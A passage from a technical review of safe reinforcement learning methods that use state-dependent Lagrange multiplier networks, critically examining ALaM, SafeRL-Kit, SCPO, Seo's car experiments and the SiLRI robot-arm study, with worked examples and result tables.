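|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.08 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.02 | 1.95 |

Plain dual ascent cycles forever at this step size. With the penalty, the error in the multiplier falls to 2/(2 + ρ) of its previous value in every round, which is 2/7 for ρ = 5.

The quadratic penalty also helps when the policy lags behind the multiplier. In the previous section's example, where the policy takes only one small gradient step per multiplier update, the penalty raises the friction in the spring equation from 2 to 2 + ρ. With ρ = 2.5, the cost falls steadily towards the limit and reaches 2.05 after 16 updates. Without the penalty, it has swung down to 1.81 by then.

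### Raising the penalty

A larger ρ reduces violations faster but makes the policy's objective steeper, so Zhang and colleagues raise it gradually with a rule that Dai and colleagues had used for APPO. They measure the total violation as

v = the square root of the average over s of max{F(s), −λ(s)/ρ}²,

and multiply ρ by 1.01 whenever v exceeds 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

In practice ρ probably reaches the maximum early and stays there. At ρ = 5 the threshold is 0.2, and in a batch of 256 states a single state with a violation above 3.2 is enough to exceed it. Infeasible states in the replay buffer have lasting violations and keep v up. If ρ starts at 1, it needs 162 increases to reach 5, which takes about 32,000 gradient steps. (Zhang and colleagues do not list the starting value.)

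They justify capping ρ by the "exact penalty" property of the augmented Lagrangian, which says that its optimum solves the original problem once ρ exceeds some finite value. This holds only if the multiplier is already correct. In the first round of the table, where λ is 0 and ρ is 5, the cost is 0.29 above the limit. The violation disappears as λ approaches 2, so a capped ρ still depends on good multipliers.

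### SAC-ALaM

The full algorithm, SAC-ALaM, combines this with soft actor-critic and uses the cost value for F. A limit of zero would make the policy too cautious, so Zhang and colleagues require the cost value to stay below 0.1, which corresponds to about one violation in 1,000 steps.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, policy and critics | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate, multiplier network | 0.00001 |
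| Training steps between multiplier updates | 200 |
| Gradient steps in each multiplier update | 5 |
| Sampled actions per state for estimating F | 5 |
| Batch size | 256 |

The method averages over five sampled actions partly to reduce the bias in its quadratic term. The square of a noisy estimate exceeds the square of the true value, on average, by the variance of the noise, and averaging five independent samples cuts this excess to a fifth.

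SAC-ALaM also trains two cost critics and uses the larger estimate, whereas feasible actor-critic trains only one. This guards against underestimating danger, but because the tolerance is only 0.1, it can erase the slack at safe states. Suppose a state's true cost value is 0.05 and each critic is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. The larger estimate then averages 0.10, which leaves no slack on average to lower the multiplier, although the state is safe.

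### Regression and gradient ascent

Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient ascent on a network's weights does not carry out dual ascent on the multipliers, because the network distorts each step. The kernel in the previous section describes this distortion. Their remedy is to compute the value that each multiplier should take and train the network to output it, by minimising

the average over s of (λ_w(s) − λ_target(s))²,

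where w are the network's weights.

The first gradient step of this regression has the same direction as gradient ascent. Before that step the network still outputs the old multiplier λ(s), so where the maximum in the target does not cut anything off, λ_w(s) − λ_target(s) is −ρF(s). The gradient of the loss is then −2ρ times the average of F(s)∇λ_w(s), and a descent step with learning rate β gives

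w ← w + 2βρ × the average over s of F(s) ∇λ_w(s).

This is the gradient ascent update of feasible actor-critic with a step size of 2βρ, so it spreads from state to state in the same way. Any advantage of regression must therefore come from the cut-off at zero or from the later steps.

With a tolerance of 0.1, F(s) is never below −0.1. Since ρ is at most 5, the target is at most 0.5 below λ(s), so the cut-off applies only where λ(s) is below 0.5. There it prevents safe states from pulling the weights towards negative multipliers.

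Later steps can make a bigger difference if the target stays fixed. For example, suppose the linear function λ(x) = w₀ + w₁x from the previous section is trained on a batch with half its samples at a safe state x = 0 (violation −0.1) and half at a hazard x = 1 (violation 1). If both multipliers are 2, ρ = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the targets are 1.9 and 3. The table compares a fixed target with one that the algorithm recomputes from the current network before every step, with the violations held constant.

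| Gradient steps | λ(0), fixed target | λ(1), fixed target | λ(0), recomputed | λ(1), recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 2.19 | 2.09 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 2.45 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 1.91 | 2.99 | 11.00 | 21.00 |

With a fixed target, the regression eventually undoes the spread and both multipliers reach their correct values. After five steps, however, the safe state's multiplier is still rising, and it takes 43 steps to return to its starting value. With a recomputed target, every step is another step of gradient ascent, and the spread never reverses.

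It is unclear whether SAC-ALaM keeps the target fixed or recomputes it at every step. In the theory, the target contains the multiplier from the previous round, which is fixed. In the practical algorithm's loss, the target contains the current network λ_w inside a stop-gradient operator, which treats the target as a constant when computing one gradient but does not keep it the same from one step to the next. The pseudocode takes five steps on this loss and has no frozen copy of the network. Read literally, the algorithm recomputes the target at every step, and its multiplier update differs from gradient ascent only in the cut-off at zero and the step size.

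*A Stochastic Composite Augmented Lagrangian Method For Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fits a neural network that gives a multiplier for each state and action, in a method for reinforcement learning without safety limits. A survey, *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025), describes this kind of regression with a separate target network for the multipliers. Adding a target network for the multipliers to SAC-ALaM would be a small change.

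Even a fixed target would not prevent the forgetting described in the previous section, because hazards missing from a batch have no targets. Like the plain network, SAC-ALaM relies only on the old transitions in its replay buffer to limit this forgetting.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about ALaM. First, the multipliers converge weakly to an optimal multiplier function, meaning that their averages over any fixed region converge, though values at single states need not. Second, any policy that ALaM's sequence of policies approaches in the same weak sense is the best policy satisfying the pointwise constraint.

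The key step in the first proof is that an update never moves the multipliers further from an optimal multiplier function λ*:

‖λ_new − λ*‖² ≤ ‖λ_old − λ*‖² − ‖λ_new − λ_old‖².

The updates must then shrink to zero, because otherwise the distance would eventually become negative. In the table for s = 0, the first update moves λ from 0 to 1.43. Its squared distance from 2 falls from 4 to 0.33, well below the 1.96 that the inequality allows.

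The proofs assume that the reward is concave and F convex in the policy, but obstacle avoidance violates the convexity of F. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, F is zero for both. Convexity would then require F to be at most zero for the policy halfway between them, which drives straight into the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is needed to guarantee a solution, and that the usual workaround, which uses state densities, is hard to extend to a limit at every state. The earlier example with starts at X and Y shows one reason.

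**Continuity.** The proofs also need a strong form of continuity, in which costs must converge at each state even when the policies converge only on average. The one-step example violates this. As n grows, the average of the policy u(s) = 1 + ½ sin(ns) over any interval approaches 1, but its costs keep oscillating by half a unit around those of the constant policy u = 1. The method still converges in that example, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

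The theorems assume exact function approximation, meaning that in each round the policy fully minimises the augmented Lagrangian and the multiplier function then reaches its target at every state. Under this assumption, an update at one state does not affect the others. The theorems therefore support the quadratic penalty and the choice of target, but they do not show that regression trains a network more reliably than gradient ascent.

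The proof measures distances to an optimal multiplier λ*, so it requires one to exist, but Zhang and colleagues do not list this among their assumptions. An optimal multiplier may not exist even when their listed conditions hold. In the earlier example with cost u² and a limit of zero, no finite multiplier produces the best action. ALaM's action still approaches zero there, but its multiplier reaches about 50 after 1,000 updates at ρ = 5 and keeps growing. This example is close to the setting of their theory, which uses a non-negative cost value with a limit of zero. The practical algorithm's tolerance of 0.1 restores some slack.

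Infeasible starting states are a more serious problem for the theorems. The constraint covers every start with positive probability, so if one start is infeasible, the problem has no solution and no optimal multiplier exists. At the start s = 2 in the one-step example, the smallest possible violation is 2, so with ρ = 5 the target rises by at least 10 every round. Yu and colleagues handled such states by capping the multiplier and proving what happens as the cap grows. Zhang and colleagues cap ρ but describe no cap on λ(s). The problem arises in their benchmarks when the agent enters a hazard, since every state inside one is infeasible.

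### Eight benchmark tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five agents: a point, a car, a swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. Depending on the task, the agent has to move fast under a speed limit, reach goals, follow a circle inside a bounded area, or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

The baselines with soft actor-critic as their base were

- a scalar multiplier;
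- the plain multiplier network;
- a scalar multiplier with PID control;
- ASAC, an adaptation of APPO;
- feasible policy iteration.

The comparison also included two on-policy methods, P3O and CRPO. The shared base removes the main weakness of the 2021 tests, in which feasible actor-critic was the only off-policy method.

Zhang and colleagues present their results as learning curves, without a table of final values. They report that SAC-ALaM learned safe policies with high returns on every task. PID control and ASAC reduced the oscillations somewhat, but often lowered the return. The on-policy methods had difficulty satisfying the constraint even in the easier goal tasks. They learn from each transition only briefly, so a fixed budget of 4 million steps favours the off-policy methods.

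The methods differed most clearly on the button tasks. The scalar multiplier, P3O and CRPO severely violated the constraints there, while feasible policy iteration, PID control and the plain multiplier network were so cautious that their returns suffered.

The summary across all eight tasks averages the last 10% of each run and rescales the results so that the best method on each task scores 1 and the worst scores 0. SAC-ALaM has the best combined return and cost, with narrower confidence intervals than the others. This scale does not show how large the original differences are. If three methods have returns of 20, 18 and 0, they score 1, 0.9 and 0, but without the third method the second would score 0. When two methods are both within the cost tolerance, the one with the lower cost still scores better.

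Some of the baselines may have been weaker than necessary. Zhang and colleagues give no values or tuning procedure for the three gains in PID control. They also describe ASAC only as APPO adapted to soft actor-critic, without saying whether its multiplier is a scalar or a network. If it is a scalar, the experiment does not test their claim that APPO's remedy has only a limited effect on multiplier networks.

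### The ablation with gradient ascent

The ablation in the previous section is the most informative experiment. Training became less stable when gradient ascent replaced regression, so the quadratic penalty alone, as implemented there, was not enough to stabilise the network.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by saying that gradient ascent follows local violations and fails to approximate the target. The calculation above makes this explanation incomplete, since the first regression step is itself gradient ascent. Three differences between the two versions could account for the gap:

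- a target that stays fixed over the five steps, if the code does hold it fixed;
- the cut-off at zero;
- the size of the steps.

The step size is a plausible cause because the regression gradient contains the factor 2ρ, which is 10 at the maximum penalty. Unless the optimiser rescales the gradients, the regression and gradient ascent versions change the multipliers at different speeds under the same learning rate. Zhang and colleagues do not give the learning rate or the number of steps for the gradient ascent version. In Seo's experiments, a tenfold change in the multiplier's learning rate turned a stable run into a failing one, so a difference in step size could have a large effect.

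Three experiments would distinguish between these explanations: a run with a frozen target, a run with a recomputed target, and a learning-rate sweep for gradient ascent. A further run, with regression but no quadratic penalty in the policy's objective, would show how much each of these two parts of ALaM contributes.

Zhang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, their method is the first to stabilise the training of multiplier networks. Bohez and colleagues had reported steadier training with a capped and rescaled network in 2019, although almost every state in their task was feasible. The ALaM paper is a preprint from Tsinghua University, where Ma and colleagues developed feasible actor-critic, and Shengbo Eben Li is an author of both papers. No independent group appears to have replicated the ALaM results yet.

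## Tests by other groups and on real robots

The researchers who developed multiplier networks for safety also ran most of the tests described so far. Three other sets of comparisons come from a benchmarking toolkit, a robotics lab at Carnegie Mellon University, and Seo's thesis. A fourth team has trained real robot arms with a multiplier network, but to enforce a constraint unrelated to safety.

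### Two driving tasks on one base algorithm

Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind ALaM, developed the SafeRL-Kit toolkit. They work at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, so they are institutionally close to the original group, but none of them co-wrote the 2021 paper on feasible actor-critic.

They built feasible actor-critic and a scalar-multiplier method on TD3, an off-policy algorithm that learns a deterministic policy. Both versions used the same network sizes, critics and cost limit of 0.1, so the comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of the multiplier network than the 2021 tests did.

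In SpeedLimit, the first task, a simulated race car earns reward for driving along an avenue and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends above 1.5 m/s. In MetaDrive, the second, a car drives through dense traffic toward a series of markers and incurs a cost of 1 when it hits something or leaves the road. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows a third method from the same team, which replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

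| Task | Measure | Scalar multiplier | Feasible actor-critic | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | Return | 565.5 ± 69.3 | 631.6 ± 34.9 | 684.9 ± 3.2 |
| SpeedLimit | Cost per episode | 7.3 ± 3.1 | 7.8 ± 5.2 | 5.4 ± 0.5 |
| MetaDrive | Success rate | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| MetaDrive | Cost per episode | 9.2 ± 4.9 | 3.3 ± 0.5 | 4.3 ± 0.7 |

In SpeedLimit the multiplier network made no measurable difference to safety. In MetaDrive it cut the cost per episode by 64%, but the car reached its destination slightly less often.

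Neither method met the limit. By the bound derived earlier for the 10% danger rate, an agent that keeps its cost value at or below 0.1 at every state it visits commits on average at most 0.1 + 499 × 0.001, or about 0.6, violations in a 500-step episode. Feasible actor-critic averaged 7.8 in SpeedLimit, where episodes last at most 500 steps. A car can obey a speed limit by driving slowly, so infeasible starts can't explain the excess.

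Zhang and colleagues also report that raising the multiplier's learning rate can sharply degrade both methods, especially feasible actor-critic. They recommend a rate far below the policy's learning rate, and used one thirtieth of that rate in their own runs.

### A fixed penalty in place of the network

The fixed-penalty method minimises, over states from the buffer, the average of

−Q(s, a) + κ max{0, Q_c(s, a) − d}, with κ = 5.

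The penalty depends on the state even without a network, because each state in effect has a multiplier of 0 when its cost is below the limit and 5 when it is above.

This relies on the exact penalty property, also mentioned in connection with ALaM. If κ exceeds the largest optimal multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. In the one-step example, the start s = 1 needs a multiplier of 4. With κ = 5, the best action there is u = 1, which meets the limit exactly, but with κ = 3 the agent violates the limit, as it did when the multiplier was capped at 3.

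The designer therefore has to guess a large enough κ, which is the same problem as choosing a cap. Infeasible states don't cause divergence, though, because κ never grows. Zhang and colleagues found that the results hardly changed once κ was large enough. They attribute the method's steadiness to its loss function, which stays the same throughout training.

This result weakens the case for multiplier networks, since a constant multiplier did about as well as a trained network or better on these two tasks, with less to tune.

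### Six tasks with the same base

The same team ran a wider comparison in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2023), again using TD3, a limit of 0.1 and five seeds. The SpeedLimit task now used a four-legged robot instead of a car. The other tasks were balancing a pole, flying a quadrotor along a path inside a permitted area, reaching a goal in Safety Gym, pushing a cube with a robot arm, and driving.

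The table gives the return and the percentage of steps with a violation, both in tests after training and over the whole of training.

| Task | Return, scalar | Return, FAC | Test violations (%), scalar | Test violations (%), FAC | Training violations (%), scalar | Training violations (%), FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 897.3 ± 77.8 | 978.8 ± 12.1 | 27.17 ± 14.00 | 1.07 ± 0.58 | 8.01 | 1.85 |
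| Pole balancing | 231.6 ± 2.1 | 214.2 ± 19.4 | 0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 9.05 | 2.07 |
| Path tracking | 240.5 ± 2.0 | 218.3 ± 29.0 | 5.77 ± 2.27 | 6.33 ± 3.55 | 12.18 | 11.92 |
| Safety Gym goal | 12.28 ± 0.87 | 9.66 ± 1.24 | 2.47 ± 0.41 | 1.84 ± 0.88 | 4.31 | 3.97 |
| Cube pushing | 0.77 ± 0.35 | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 6.28 ± 4.44 | 3.48 ± 2.55 | 10.37 | 4.28 |
| Driving | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 1.85 ± 0.98 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 2.33 | 1.30 |

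After training, feasible actor-critic was clearly safer on the SpeedLimit and driving tasks. On the other four tasks, the confidence intervals overlap. Its return was 21% lower on the Safety Gym task, and the differences in return on the other tasks are within the uncertainty.

Feasible actor-critic had a more consistent advantage during training, with fewer violations on all six tasks, clearly so on four. Part of this advantage may come from the multiplier's starting value. In SafeRL-Kit the scalar multiplier starts at zero, whereas a network with a softplus output starts at about 0.69 if the softplus input is near zero. If the later paper kept these settings, only the network method penalised danger from the first update.

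The driving row is probably not new evidence. For all four methods that appear in both papers, the violation rate equals the 2022 MetaDrive cost per episode divided by 500, to within 0.01 percentage points. In the cube-pushing row, the scalar method's test violation rate, 6.28 ± 4.44, is identical to another baseline's, which may be a copying error.

The team's own method, Unrolling Safety Layer, keeps the fixed penalty and also corrects the policy's proposed action when the agent acts. It moves the action by up to 20 small gradient steps towards lower predicted cost, stopping once the prediction is within the limit. It had the lowest test violation rate on every task except driving, where feasible actor-critic's was slightly lower. However, its return in Safety Gym was 6.36, about half the scalar method's, and each action took five times as long to compute.

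Zhang and colleagues also compared the fixed penalty without the correction to feasible actor-critic, which uses a network for its multiplier. On SpeedLimit the fixed penalty had more violations (5.05% against 1.07%). On path tracking it had far fewer (0.49% against 6.33%) and got a higher reward.

### A version with a limit of zero

Zhao, Chen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon also used feasible actor-critic as a baseline in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which compared their method, SCPO, with eight others on simulated robots ranging from a simple point to a humanoid. They added the multiplier network to trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) and set the cost limit to zero for every method.

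SCPO got close to zero cost on the point, swimmer, drone, ant and walker robots, but none of the baselines did, including TRPO-FAC, the multiplier network version. Zhao and colleagues write that feasible actor-critic relies on strong assumptions and "performs poorly in practice".

They attribute the baselines' failure to constraining the discounted sum of costs. This can't fully explain TRPO-FAC's failure because, with a limit of zero, a per-state limit on the discounted sum is equivalent to safety at every step, as the first section showed. TRPO-FAC and SCPO therefore had the same set of safe policies, so the difference in their results must come from how well each one trains.

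Feasible actor-critic failed in the opposite way when Ganai and colleagues set its limit to zero. The agent became too cautious to earn much reward. The two tests used different base algorithms, tasks and settings, so they are weak evidence about multiplier networks in general. Both used a limit at which a multiplier can never fall.

SCPO itself has no multiplier for each state. It adds to the state the highest cost so far in the episode, M, and charges the agent only when a step exceeds it:

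D = max{cost of this step − M, 0}.

If the costs in an episode are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the highest cost so far rises by 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.2. These increases add up to 0.6, the highest cost of any step. SCPO limits the expected sum of the increases, which is a single constraint on an average. If the limit is zero, a policy that meets it has zero probability of incurring a cost at any step. A positive limit applies only to the average over episodes, so half of them could reach twice the limit if the other half had no cost. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation.

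### Seo's two car tasks

Seo tested PPO with a multiplier network against PPO-Lagrangian and feasible actor-critic in two Safety Gym tasks. In the goal task, covered earlier, only feasible actor-critic had strongly fluctuating costs. The methods differed more in the second task, where a car presses buttons among more obstacles.

Seo's method reached a steady return and kept its cost within the limit from about epoch 100. PPO-Lagrangian was unstable between epochs 300 and 600 and then recovered. Feasible actor-critic learned almost nothing until about epoch 800, and its cost began to rise when its return did.

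The limit in this task was a cost of 0.3 at each step, because a limit of zero had made learning too difficult. Seo used a cost that grows with the car's depth inside a hazard, and each hazard has a radius of 0.2. A car at the centre of a single hazard therefore has a cost of 0.2, which is below the limit, so the constraint never discourages it from driving through. Only touching a moving object or pressing the wrong button, each with a cost of 1, breaks the limit.

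Feasible actor-critic may also have trained for far fewer steps than the PPO version. In Seo's tuning experiments, an epoch was 2,000 steps for feasible actor-critic and 30,000 for the PPO version, and the policy's learning rate was 60 times lower for feasible actor-critic. If the final comparison kept those settings, feasible actor-critic had trained for 1.6 million steps by epoch 800 and the PPO version for 24 million, so it would be unsurprising that feasible actor-critic learned slowly.

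### A limit on departures from human corrections

The test on real robots uses a multiplier network for a different kind of constraint. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot arm learn and takes over when it goes wrong. (This is another Zhao, at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics.) The corrections speed up learning, but people do some parts of a task better than others. Operators pick up a decorative knot in nearly the same way each time, but their movements vary widely when they try to hang it on a small hook.

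The method, SiLRI, therefore lets the robot depart from the human's behaviour only as far as the human's own variability at that state allows:

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ σ_β(s) at every state s.

Here π(s) is the robot's action, β(s) is the average human action, σ_β(s) is its standard deviation and κ is a constant. A network estimates β and σ_β from the operator's recorded actions, since no one can ask the operator what they would do in every state the robot visits.

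The multiplier λ(s) sets the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning. The policy minimises the average of

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1).

With λ(s) = 0.3, the estimated reward has 77% of the weight and imitation has 23%. As λ(s) grows, the robot copies the human more closely. The multiplier rises in states where the robot exceeds the limit and falls where it stays within it.

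This constraint avoids several difficulties described in earlier sections. The robot can always meet it by copying β(s), so no state is infeasible. The constraint concerns only the current action, so λ(s) is the correct weight for that action. The multiplier update needs no cost critic because it compares the outputs of two networks. SiLRI's constraint is therefore easier to handle than collision avoidance, and its success is limited evidence about safety constraints.

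The limit used in training is also looser than the stated one. The multiplier update compares the squared distance with κσ_β + 0.1, where κ = 6. The table shows both limits as distances.

| Human standard deviation σ_β | Stated limit, 6σ_β | Limit in training, √(6σ_β + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.30 | 1.80 | 1.38 |

Where the human is most consistent, the robot may stray nearly seven times the distance given by the formula. The limit used in training also varies much less between states, growing 3.4-fold from the first row to the last while the stated limit grows 30-fold.

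SiLRI trains four networks: a policy, a critic, the multiplier and a model of the human. The human model updates only after 50 new human samples, because the variability it estimates could otherwise shrink towards zero and make the constraint too tight. The multiplier's learning rate is a hundredth of the other networks'. Zhao and colleagues credit this slow rate and the division by λ(s) + 1 to *State-Dependent Lagrange Multipliers for State-Wise Safety in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Seo and Choi, 2025). Bohez and colleagues used the same division in 2019.

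### Eight tasks on two robot arms

Training began with 20 human demonstrations per task and took 40 to 65 minutes on a real arm. The eight tasks included folding a rag, opening a cabinet, inserting a USB plug and hanging the knot. Zhao and colleagues compared SiLRI with three methods that also learn from human help:

- HG-Dagger only imitates the human.
- HIL-SERL trains on human and robot data together, without an imitation term.
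- ConRFT uses an imitation term with a fixed weight.

On four tasks, they counted how often the robot succeeded without human help, first under the training conditions and then while someone moved the object during the attempt. The table gives their success rates as successes out of 15 trials.

| Task | Condition | HG-Dagger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | Normal | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
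| Close a bin | Disturbed | 1 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| Push a T-shaped block | Normal | 8 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Push a T-shaped block | Disturbed | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Hang a knot | Normal | 8 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Hang a knot | Disturbed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pick up a spoon | Normal | 13 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Pick up a spoon | Disturbed | 4 | 4 | 9 | 12 |

SiLRI was best or tied for best in every row. Some gaps are only two or three trials and could be chance, but the gaps for the knot and the disturbed bin are too large for that. SiLRI also learned faster. On the cabinet task it reached about 90% success after 15 minutes, while ConRFT and HIL-SERL took 10 to 20 minutes longer to reach the same level.

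Part of SiLRI's lead comes from having an imitation term. In an ablation on the bin task, removing the term delayed learning by about 13 minutes. With λ(s) replaced by a constant 0.5, learning started as quickly as with full SiLRI, but performance dropped later as more poor human corrections came in.

That ablation does not show that the multiplier has to depend on the state, because Zhao and colleagues did not test a single learned multiplier shared by all states. In the cabinet task, the average multiplier rose above 1 early in training and later settled near 0.3. A single learned multiplier could follow the same course, since it would also rise while the robot differed from the human and fall afterwards, but the constant could not. The benefit could therefore come from the weight changing over time rather than varying between states.

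### What the cost figures leave untested

These comparisons use different measures of constraint satisfaction, and most of them are averages.

| Comparison | Limit imposed | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRL-Kit | Cost value at each state | Average cost per episode |
| Unrolling Safety Layer paper | Cost value at each state | Average share of violating steps |
| SCPO paper | Expected highest cost in an episode | Average cost per episode and per step |
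| Seo's thesis | Cost of each step | Average cost per episode |
| SiLRI | Distance from the human at each state | Task success, human help, episode length |

The limits in the second column are for the method under test, except in the two SafeRL-Kit comparisons, where they are for feasible actor-critic. The SCPO paper reports the highest cost per episode only for SCPO, so SCPO cannot be compared with the other methods on that measure.

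An average above the limit shows that a policy breaks the limit in at least some states, as feasible actor-critic did in SpeedLimit, but an acceptable average doesn't show that the policy meets the limit in every state. In the pole task, feasible actor-critic violated its constraint on 0.02% of steps. A policy would have the same average if it were perfectly safe from 99 of every 100 starts and violated the constraint on 2% of steps from the remaining one. An average of exactly zero would rule out violations, but only in the states that the test runs visited. The confidence intervals describe differences between training runs, so they don't show whether a policy is less safe from some states than from others.

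Average cost can also change for reasons unrelated to safety at each state. In the humanoid task, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several baselines. It took longer routes around the hazards, so its episodes contained more steps.

The 2021 count of test episodes above the danger limit came closer to a state-by-state measure than any of these averages, although it combined runs from different starting states. Zhao and colleagues could have reported the share of sampled states where the robot exceeded the limit. This would have taken almost no extra computation, because SiLRI's multiplier update already computes how far the robot is from the limit at each of those states.
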